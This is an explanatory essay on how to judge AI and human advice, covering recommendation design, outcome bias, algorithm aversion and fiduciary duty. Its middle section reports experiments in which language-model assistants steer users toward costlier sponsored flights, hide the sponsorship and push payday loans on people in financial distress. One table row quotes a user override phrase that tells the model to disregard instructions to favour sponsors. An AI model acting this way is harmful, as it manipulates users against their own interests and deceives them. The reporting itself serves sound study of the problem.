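If the tool made the decision itself, it would detain anyone whose risk was above 25%, because a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention. A tool that only advises a judge does better with a 50% threshold, because that gives the judge more information and the judge already takes into account how bad each error is.

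Fear of blame does little damage in this example, and the tool is worth having even if the judge never dares to overrule a recommendation to detain. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, every possible rule for giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving none. The danger is greatest in hard cases, where the judge may well be wrong either way and agreeing with the tool feels safer.

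They propose two remedies. If judges are reluctant to overrule "detain", the tool should recommend it less often. It can also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the judge knows the case is borderline and has no recommendation to contradict. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, compared several designs in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful design was based on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, and was meant to influence only the decisions they were unsure about. Its users made better decisions than people without advice and better decisions than the best algorithm made alone. Even an employer who cares only about the firm's aims may therefore get better decisions by giving less advice.

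### When the designer profits at the user's expense

A company can use the same techniques to get a traveller to buy the expensive ticket. If a recommendation succeeds whenever it serves the designer's payoff function, then persuading someone to overpay counts as a success. This is the main objection to using the designer's values. Researchers have tested how readily language models will act in a company's interest.

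Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines whose tickets earned the booking company a commission. When a user asked for help, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

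Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

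Other tests gave the models subtler ways to serve the sponsor. When the user asked to book with a particular airline that had no sponsorship deal, models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average 65% of those replies concealed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares or flight times, so a check for factual accuracy would have missed the problem. In the most worrying test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Of the ten models with reported results for this test, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended one, while the other nine did so in at least 60% of trials.

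*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models, ten with open weights and two from OpenAI, and then added a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
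| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

According to the paper's title, the table produced the improvement, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone produced most of the improvement. Asking for independent advice, without saying what the user wanted from it, helped much less. Stating a payoff function seems to be a good defence for people who know they need one and can say what they want in a sentence.

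The exact rates are less certain than the decimals suggest, because another language model classified each reply. Three such graders put the open models' starting rate at 47%, 65% and 71% on the same replies. All three put it below 2% after the request for a table, so that result is much more certain. The payday-loan result came from a keyword search rather than a grader. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues doubt that clever prompts or comparison websites would protect a user in that position.

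The models did not consistently serve the company's interests either. In both experiments the sponsored fare was $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. A user who buys a $1,350 ticket instead of a $600 one pays $750 more whatever the commission, but the booking company earns $270 from the sale at a 20% commission and only $13.50 at 1%. Yet when Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations changed by no more than 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 points. The model favoured the sponsored fare by default but mostly did not recommend it to users who could not afford it.

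*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 participants, who were not real customers, chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. On a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot came with a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

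Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, and the rate fell by only about 5 percentage points once they learned which books the chatbot had been promoting. By this test, persuasion changed what people chose without making them value it less. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, and a real advertiser may promote worse products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions against treating a model's choice of a sponsored product as a measure of what the user lost. In the flight experiments, the researchers ensured there was a loss by making the flights similar in everything but price.

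In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared AI companies' official statements about advertising as of May 2026. OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT are clearly labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers, while Google may place them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI-written search summaries. Perplexity says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products. Anthropic says that Claude will stay ad-free and that advertisers will not influence its responses. Meta says that it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its platforms.

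A company that keeps such a promise differs from the booking company in the experiments, which told its assistant to favour sponsors. But the promise only rules out certain influences on an answer. A company could keep it and still judge its assistant by how often people come back rather than by whether its answers helped them.

### Would a duty of loyalty help?

One proposal is to treat the company as a fiduciary, which, like a trustee, must act in the interests of people who depend on its judgement. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants already meet the conditions when people use the assistants over a long period. The developer controls things that matter to users' welfare, users can't check how it exercises that control, and they come to rely on it. Most importantly, the developer has in effect undertaken to act for users by designing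 an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for their interests. Lange holds that terms of service denying this undertaking do not cancel it.

The developer therefore owes users four duties. Loyalty means not putting the developer's interests above the user's. Care includes looking for harms users can't see for themselves, such as a slow drift into delusion over months of conversation. Candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes, and good faith requires it to use its control for purposes users would reasonably expect.

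Loyalty would restrict how a developer measures success. Lange sees no conflict in training an assistant on evidence that users have benefited. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, and relying on them becomes disloyal if the developer knows they mislead but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

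Correcting the assistant's answers doesn't remove the developer's conflict of interest. Suppose a developer finds that its assistant flatters people and retrains it until it stops. The developer still profits when users stay longer and still controls the next update, so users must again rely on its conflicted judgement. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she profits from, which breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds. The developer could therefore wrong a user even when its assistant's advice is good by the user's own values and turns out well.

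Fiduciary practice requires people to eliminate a conflict of interest if they can, neutralise it if they can't, and stop the activity if they can do neither. Lange mostly proposes ways to neutralise the conflict. Developers would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, submit their training methods to independent review, record the reasons for their decisions, and make identifiable people answerable for them. Lange expects this to be harder than in financial advice, where a commission is distinct from the advice, because an AI developer may be training the assistant on the measure that creates the conflict. If engineers cannot separate that measure from the training, the developer would have to stop the activity.

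The duties also restrain developers who mean well. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant resist users' requests more often, believing this is good for them and expecting to lose business. On Lange's account, the change is loyal but breaches good faith, because people who signed up for the earlier assistant never authorised the developer to impose its own view of their good, even if that view is correct.

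In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a broader proposal, which would treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. In reply, Lange limits the claim to extended use of AI assistants and offers it as an addition to regulation. Others hold that fiduciary duties are just the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, someone who knowingly accepts a free assistant in return for some commercial influence may have no complaint. Lange leaves that dispute open.

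The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues for a less demanding rule, under which policymakers would ensure either that AI agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. The e-book experiment gives reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough, since most participants who had seen the warning and the labels still chose a sponsored book. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* prefers the rule for estate agents, who cannot represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest.

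Loyalty to the user is a good answer for someone asking a chatbot about their own health or money, but it fits the lending office badly. An assistant loyal to the prejudiced loan manager would help him favour his own group. Lange also limits the argument to people who use an assistant voluntarily, and leaves workplaces and other institutions for later work. In the lending office, the applicants, who are not the tool's users, are the ones who depend on it and have no way to check it.

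## The case for judging by what happened

Suppose a lender, its loan manager and its applicants agree on how bad it is to refuse a reliable borrower and how bad it is to lend to an unreliable one. The lender's AI tool recommends a loan to a baker, the manager approves it, and the bakery closes within a year. The lender, manager and applicants may still disagree about whether the recommendation failed.

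People seek advice to get results, which is the simplest reason to judge a recommendation by its outcome. B went to the surgeon for a better knee, and an accurate estimate of the odds was useful only for getting one. If clients keep ending up worse off than they would have been without the advice, the adviser's careful reasoning is a poor excuse.

Results are also harder to explain away than reasons or intentions. An adviser can nearly always give a sensible reason for a recommendation, and a language model can give one for either side of a question. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's record of misleading students counted against it only when they saw the right answers.

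A track record can also expose a bad adviser when nobody can check its reasoning. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes an early example. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of statistical formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour found an average advantage of 10% for the formulas. Experts were sceptical of Meehl's findings. They could discuss each case in depth, while a formula only combined a few numbers, so an evaluator who compared the quality of the reasoning instead of the results might well have sided with the experts.

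Even the psychologists best known for criticising judgement by results accept part of this case. Baron and Hershey (1988) say in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that outcomes are fair evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. If all we know is that a space shuttle has crashed, it is reasonable to start by suspecting a bad decision.

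### What would have happened anyway

A good result after a recommendation doesn't show that the recommendation caused it. The benefit of advice is a difference between two outcomes:

benefit of advice = outcome with the advice − outcome without it

Suppose 100 people follow an adviser's recommendation and 75 do well. If 70 would have done well anyway, the advice added 5 successes. Another adviser takes harder cases, and only 50 of its 100 followers do well. If just 30 would have done well without the advice, it added 20 successes, despite the adviser's lower success rate.

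The benefit of advice depends on what the person would have done without it. A had the recommended surgery and suffered the complication, an outcome A values at 0. If A would otherwise have taken medication, which A values at 80, the benefit of the advice was −80. If A had already decided on surgery, the benefit was 0, because the advice changed nothing.

These subtractions are easy only because the result of medication is certain in the invented case. A real patient either has the operation or doesn't, and nobody observes how the other choice would have gone. Comparing people who followed the advice with people who rejected it doesn't solve the problem, since the followers may have been healthier or more careful to begin with.

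A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the advice at random. The two groups are then alike on average, so the difference in their results estimates the average benefit. Researchers have run such trials with risk scores in bail courts and with GPT-4o's personal advice.

Strictly, a trial of this kind measures the benefit of having access to advice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, points out that workers with an AI tool may accept, edit or ignore its suggestions. Using the tool also changed how they dealt with customers after the AI-assisted stage of the conversation. An evaluator who looked only at accepted suggestions would miss that part of the effect.

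A trial also measures only the average effect, not whether the advice helped a particular person. Suppose that 75% of people succeed with the advice and 70% succeed without it. Out of every 100 people, the advice may have helped 5 who would have failed and harmed nobody. Or it may have helped all 30 who would have failed and harmed 25 who would have succeeded. Both cases produce 75 successes, so even a larger trial could not tell them apart.

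For a follower who did well, the chance that the advice made the difference could therefore be anywhere from 5 in 75 to 30 in 75, or about 7% to 40%. Of the 25 who did badly, anywhere from none to all might have done better without the advice. A regulator deciding whether to allow the adviser can use the average if it is willing to accept one person's loss for another's gain, but a patient can't learn from the average whether the advice harmed her.

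### How much one result can teach

Results also depend on luck. Suppose that, in similar cases, a good adviser's recommendations succeed 80% of the time and a poor adviser's 60%. An evaluator considers a new adviser equally likely to be good or poor. Then the adviser's first recommendation fails.

Imagine 100 good advisers and 100 poor ones, each making one recommendation. The good advisers produce 20 failures and the poor ones 40, so a third of the failures come from good advisers. In the notation of probability, this is Bayes' rule:

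P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1/3

If the recommendation had succeeded, the evaluator would have compared 80 successes from good advisers with 60 from poor ones, and the probability would have risen to 80/140, or 4/7. The same method works for longer records:

| Record so far | Probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|
| One failure | 33% |
| One success | 57% |
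| One failure and two successes | 47% |
| One failure and three successes | 54% |
| Eight successes in 10 | 71% |
| Twenty-four successes in 30 | 94% |

A failure lowers the probability that an adviser is good by 17 percentage points, while a success raises it by only 7. This is because failures are twice as common among poor advisers as among good ones, but successes are only a third more common among good advisers. It therefore takes three successes to outweigh one failure, and someone who loses trust faster than they gain it may be reasoning well.

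The table assumes that the evaluator knows the two possible success rates. An evaluator who has only two advisers' records, and wants to know whether one adviser is really better, needs more cases. By the usual standards, a statistical test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the advisers are equally good, and should detect a real difference 80% of the time. For success rates of 80% and 60%, the number of cases needed from each adviser is

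n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81.1

which rounds up to 82. The 0.7 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard (allowing for a difference in either direction), and 0.84 comes from the 80% standard. With 82 cases each, the better adviser would have about 66 successes and the worse one about 49. A smaller difference takes far more cases. Detecting the 5-point benefit in the earlier example, 75% against 70%, would take about 1,250 people in each group.

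A patient can't collect the results of 82 knee operations as a hospital can, so track records are most useful to institutions, researchers and regulators, who can pool many people's results and publish them. Even they may struggle to keep up with AI systems, because a company may replace a model before anyone has finished counting its results.

These calculations also help separate learning from bias. An evaluator who trusts an adviser less after a failure, because the failure is evidence of the adviser's quality, has learned something. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, when the result adds no information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey illustrate the difference with cards. If you draw a red card from a deck of unknown composition, you learn something about the deck, but if you draw one from an ordinary deck and put it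 back, you learn nothing, because you already knew that half the cards were red.

A complication can be evidence against a recommendation to operate when the risk was uncertain. If everyone knows that the operation goes wrong 10% of the time, one complication is no reason to think less of the advice. But suppose the 10% estimate came from an AI system, and the surgeon thinks it equally likely that the true rate is 30%. One complication then raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 75%, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The surgeon would have good reason to check the system's estimate before recommending the operation to anyone else.

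### Do people judge decisions by luck?

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether results affect people's ratings of decisions even when the results add no new information. In the first, students rated decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

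| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Effect of a good result rather than a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for the decision, 3.4 for competence |
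| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose gambles for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less |

A student who suspected that the physician had overlooked something could fairly have taken the patient's death as evidence of a mistake. The third experiment left little room for that suspicion. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The researchers told students that a fair roulette wheel would decide the result and that the man knew nothing they didn't. Students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

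The students also learned what would have happened if he had chosen differently, which real patients never do. When he took the $200, they rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so their judgment of him depended on luck in the option he turned down, too.

The fifth experiment is the closest to choosing an adviser. Another student drew a card from each of two decks, and a red card won $20 for both that student and the participant. One deck was half red, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. Some participants read about a student who drew from the mystery deck first, won, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching was a mistake, because the red card suggested that the mystery deck had plenty of them. Others read about a student who drew from the mystery deck, lost, and sensibly switched. Although the winner had made worse use of the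 evidence, 13 of the 29 participants who read about the winner became more willing to let that student choose for them, compared with 3 of the 29 who read about the loser.

These were small experiments with students at one university. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then repeated the first experiment's bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8% risk.

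Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Ratings of the patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90. In standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary, the gaps were 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The gaps in the 1988 experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two sets are hard to compare because the students in that experiment rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

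Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their first experiment whether the outcome should count, and seven said it should not. Participants in the replication answered the same question, and their average was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant the outcome should definitely count. Only 44 people leaned against counting it. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a gap of 0.64 standard deviations.

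The 44 were therefore biased by their own standard. It is less clear that everyone else was. Some may have thought that a physician whose patient died had probably missed a warning sign, which the description of the case did not rule out. That could explain why failure counted against physicians more than against patients. Others may have meant only that the decision worked out well. But if they would also refuse to consult the unlucky physician again, they would be making the same mistake as the students with the cards.

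Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from praising lucky decisions and how much from blaming unlucky ones.

### What people do after an adviser errs

Participants in the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues had money at stake, unlike people who rate a stranger's decision. In the first study, 361 people used information from business school students' applications to forecast each student's class percentile. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw how the model did on 15 practice cases, some saw how they did themselves, and others saw both or neither. Each then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

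In practice the model was more accurate, missing by an average of 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for participants who made their own forecasts alongside it. But seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had seen both sets of results, the figures were 2.63 and 2.66. Seeing the results lowered people's confidence in the model much more than their confidence in themselves, even though their own errors were larger. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

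Dietvorst and colleagues called this "algorithm aversion". They found it again when people chose between the model and another participant, and when people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which the model's errors were about half the size of people's. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In the four studies that varied what people saw, even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who hadn't seen its results, although in one study the difference could be due to chance.

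The practice results did contain information, so this isn't quite outcome bias. Someone who expected a nearly perfect model was right to lower that expectation after seeing it miss by 23 points. The mistake was to overlook how the model compared with the alternative. The bonus depended on whether the model was better, and the practice cases usually showed that it was.

Logg and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice credited to an algorithm, which looks like a contradiction. They called this "algorithm appreciation", and it was not limited to guessing a person's weight from a photograph. When participants forecast the chart positions of songs, the weight of advice was 0.37 for an algorithm and 0.21 for other people. When they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a possible date, it was 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited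 mostly through a society for the study of decision-making, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics expected people to favour human advice.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who hadn't seen any results also chose the model more often than the human. Their own participants never saw how the adviser had performed. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, and the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found appeared after participants saw the algorithm err.

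Researchers have since used "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, applies the term to any rejection of correct advice. The rate was about 45% in both groups, and rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting incorrect advice. But because this measure depends on the outcome, someone with good grounds for doubting a recommendation counts as averse if it turns out to be right. The 45% therefore doesn't show how many rejections were unreasonable.

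The evidence is mixed on whether people punish an algorithm's errors more than a person's. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments, published in 2017 and 2022, in which reliance on an algorithm fell faster after bad advice than reliance on a human did. It also cites several in which people relied on an algorithm more as they watched it succeed.

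Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), followed people for longer after an error. Their 87 participants each played the manager of a flood protection organisation, forecasting a river's level ten times and stacking sandbags to match. Half received advice from an "algorithm" and half identical advice from an "expert". The first recommendation was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

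After the bad recommendation, the researchers found no sign that the algorithm lost more influence than the expert. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the weight of advice rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference after the error, and the evidence for the algorithm's larger rise is fairly weak. Still, the study suggests that one early failure won't necessarily put people off permanently if they can see the adviser doing well afterwards.

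A larger experiment removed any real difference between the advisers. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people 24 records, each a row of eight successes and failures, and analysed the answers of 810. Some participants believed the records came from an AI model predicting share prices, others believed they came from a person doing the same, and others believed they came from dice rolls. For each record, participants said whether they would count on the next result being a success.

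Each record of mostly successes had a counterpart with the successes and failures swapped. The share of people who counted on success was higher after the mostly successful record by 56 percentage points for the AI model, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. A simple comparison found no clear difference between the increases for the AI model and the human, but a more detailed analysis found a slightly stronger response to the human's record. After mostly failures, people were slightly less likely to count on the human than on the AI model, the opposite of the pattern expected from algorithm aversion.

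Oddly, people learned least from the record of dice rolls, which was probably the most informative. Each row of rolls used a fixed but unknown threshold for success, so past results were good evidence about the next roll. The success of eight guesses about share prices probably depends much more on luck. People also tended to expect a failure after a recent run of successes with the dice, which is the gambler's fallacy.

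This experiment tested what people believe about a track record but not how they act on a recommendation, since nobody received one. Still, together with the flood study and the work by Jones and colleagues on chatbots, it gives little support to the idea that people generally judge an AI adviser more harshly than a human one for its failures. These newer studies fit the simpler explanation that people respond to results they can see, whether the adviser is an AI or a person, though they may respond too strongly or too weakly.

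Gill and colleagues had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a human opponent, with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's moves. In each round, a player made a first choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept the choice or switched. Players whose algorithm made more winning recommendations in the first five rounds rejected its advice less often later. The more losing recommendations it made in the first 20 rounds, the more often they rejected its advice afterwards. The success of their own first choices made no detectable difference.

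Players also reacted to the latest result. They rejected the next recommendation 21% of the time after following the advice and winning, and 33% of the time after following it and losing. Because the opponent's move was visible, they could see how the other choice would have turned out, but they seemed to use this information only after a loss. When players had rejected the advice and lost, seeing that it would have won made them more likely to accept the next recommendation, but when they had rejected it and won, seeing that it would have lost made no detectable difference.

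A player can learn very little about such an algorithm from one round. Always following its advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%. Someone who thought it equally likely that the algorithm was this good or no help should have become only 53% confident that it was this good after a win. By the standards that require 82 cases from each of the two advisers above, a player would need about 1,800 rounds with the advice and 1,800 without it to detect the difference, but the game lasted 50 rounds.

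## The case for judging by what could be expected at the time

The algorithm in the rock–paper–scissors experiment was worth following, even though a player who always followed it would have won only 35.2% of rounds. Someone who judged its advice round by round would be disappointed in nearly two-thirds of them. An ex-ante evaluator asks whether following the advice gave the player the best chance of winning, and seeing the opponent's move doesn't change the answer.

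The main argument for this standard is that advisers control their recommendations but not their luck. A surgeon chooses what to recommend to A, but can't control whether A is among the 90 in 100 patients who recover fully or the 10 who don't. If the odds and A's values favour surgery, the surgeon can rule out the complication only by giving A worse advice. Expected value also gives advisers a standard they can follow, because they can work out which option is worth most to the patient on average even though they can't know which will turn out best.

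A hospital that rewards luck also learns the wrong lessons. Suppose it responds to A's complication by recommending medication to the next 100 patients who share A's values and odds. Each will get 80 instead of an average of 90, so together they will lose about 1,000 points. Outcome bias could also lead the hospital to keep recommending surgery to people like B because B did well.

People who judge each recommendation by the odds at the time still need results to estimate those odds. The hospital's 10% estimate of the risk, for example, comes from counting past operations.

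### On whose information?

The odds depend on whose information is used to calculate them. Suppose the hospital's AI system has a test result that A hasn't seen, and the result raises A's risk of a complication from 0.10 to 0.25. Surgery is then worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75 to A, less than the 80 A would get from medication. If the system still recommends surgery, its advice is wrong given the information it has, even though it would be right given only what A knows.

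An evaluator could use either party's information, or the information a careful adviser would have sought. The table applies each standard to a recommendation of surgery. Medication is worth 80 to A under every standard.

| Situation | A's information | The AI's information | A careful adviser's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has the bad result and A doesn't | Good: 90 | Bad: 75 | Bad: 75 |
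| The bad result is in A's file, which the AI hasn't opened | Good: 90 | Good: 90 | Bad: 75 |
| Nobody has invented the test | Good: 90 | Good: 90 | Good: 90 |

It is fair to judge A by the information A had, and A made a sensible choice given that information. Judging the adviser by A's information works poorly, because the adviser could make bad advice look good by withholding the result from A. Using the adviser's own information prevents this but rewards ignorance, since a system that never opens a file can't be faulted for withholding what it contains. The careful-adviser standard deals with both problems, but someone has to decide how much a careful adviser would find out.

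Decision theory offers a way to decide. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the value of a piece of information as the amount it adds to the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker. Suppose one patient in five gets the bad test result. For the overall risk to be 0.10, the other four must have a risk of 0.0625, which makes surgery worth 93.75 to someone with A's values. Testing first and then choosing the better option gives such patients an average of

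0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 93.75 = 91

That is 1 point more than they would get from surgery without a test. A careful adviser would order the test for A unless its cost, delay and discomfort came to more than 1 point. The test is worth nothing to B, who values medication at 95 and would do better on it whatever the result. The adviser has to ask about the patient's values first, because what else the adviser should find out depends partly on them.

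Evaluators can still be influenced by hindsight under this standard. When the system ignores A's file, A loses 5 points if the result inside is bad and nothing if it is good, but the system is equally careless in both cases. An evaluator can call the recommendation in the second row bad, but should count the carelessness as the average loss of 1 point, whatever the file turns out to contain.

"Information" can also mean the data someone holds or what they could conclude from it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that a model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has all the data the model used. But a real doctor may look at a warning sign in a scan without recognising it. A hospital with a model that would have recognised the sign can hardly defend missing it by saying that a careful doctor would have missed it too.

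The patient, A, may also know something that isn't in any file, such as a close relative's bad reaction to the same anaesthetic. A careful adviser would ask about this and tell A the test result. Once they have shared everything relevant, the first two standards lead to the same verdict.

### How the law judges brokers

American securities law uses something close to the careful-adviser standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, requires brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when recommending investments to them. The SEC explained in the release adopting this rule, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), that it would assess a broker's care "as of the time of the recommendation (and not in hindsight)".

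The rule requires brokers to use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand an investment's risks, rewards and costs. They must then have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the particular customer, and should consider reasonable alternatives that they offer. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on these duties describes the assessment as objective, so a broker's sincerity is not enough to satisfy it.

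The customer's values enter through an "investment profile". *Regulation best interest*, in the online federal code (eCFR), lists what the profile includes, such as the customer's age, finances, objectives, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. A broker who puts a cautious pensioner's savings into one speculative share has probably broken the rule even if the share doubles in price, while one who recommends a sensible mix of funds has probably kept it even if the market falls the next day.

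Brokers must also consider their recommendations together. A series of trades can be excessive even if each one, on its own, is in the customer's interest. An evaluator of a chatbot might need the same rule, because a series of replies can lead someone badly astray even if each one is reasonable.

Even if advice is judged as of the time it was given, the adviser may still have a duty to revisit it later. According to the SEC, investment advisers, who work under a separate law, generally owe their clients continuing advice and monitoring, but the new rule imposes no such duty on brokers. If A's test result arrives the day after the recommendation, the original advice still counts as good, but the hospital fails A in another way if it says nothing about the result.

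### Trust and right answers

An evaluator can also ask whether the decision-maker was right to follow the advice. Much of the research on this question uses the idea of calibrated trust, which John Lee and Katrina See set out in a 2004 review of trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Someone who expects a system to be right 90% of the time trusts it too much if it is right only 70% of the time.

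Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites Lee and See among the researchers who treat reliance as a consequence of trust, but people also follow advice for other reasons. A nurse who distrusts a system may follow its advice for lack of time to check it.

Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that is right in 70% of yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it 70% of the time. If the person can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the expected share of correct final decisions is

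0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The first term counts the right recommendations that the person follows, and the second counts the wrong ones that the person overrides. Following every recommendation would have made 70% of the decisions correct. The person therefore makes fewer correct decisions by following the system only 70% of the time because it is right 70% of the time.

The result depends on which recommendations the person follows. If a system is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, they could get every decision right by overriding only its mistakes, or just 40% right by overriding only its correct answers.

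Two groups can also reach the same accuracy by behaving very differently. Suppose one group follows every recommendation and gets 70% right. Another follows only 40% of them, all correct, and overrides the rest, including all the system's mistakes, and it also gets 70% right. The second group catches every error but rejects too much good advice, so it needs different training from the first. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would treat the two groups alike.

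### Counting appropriate reliance

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They sorted the answers with a method from Schemmer and colleagues, which counts cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

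| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two fractions summarise the table:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

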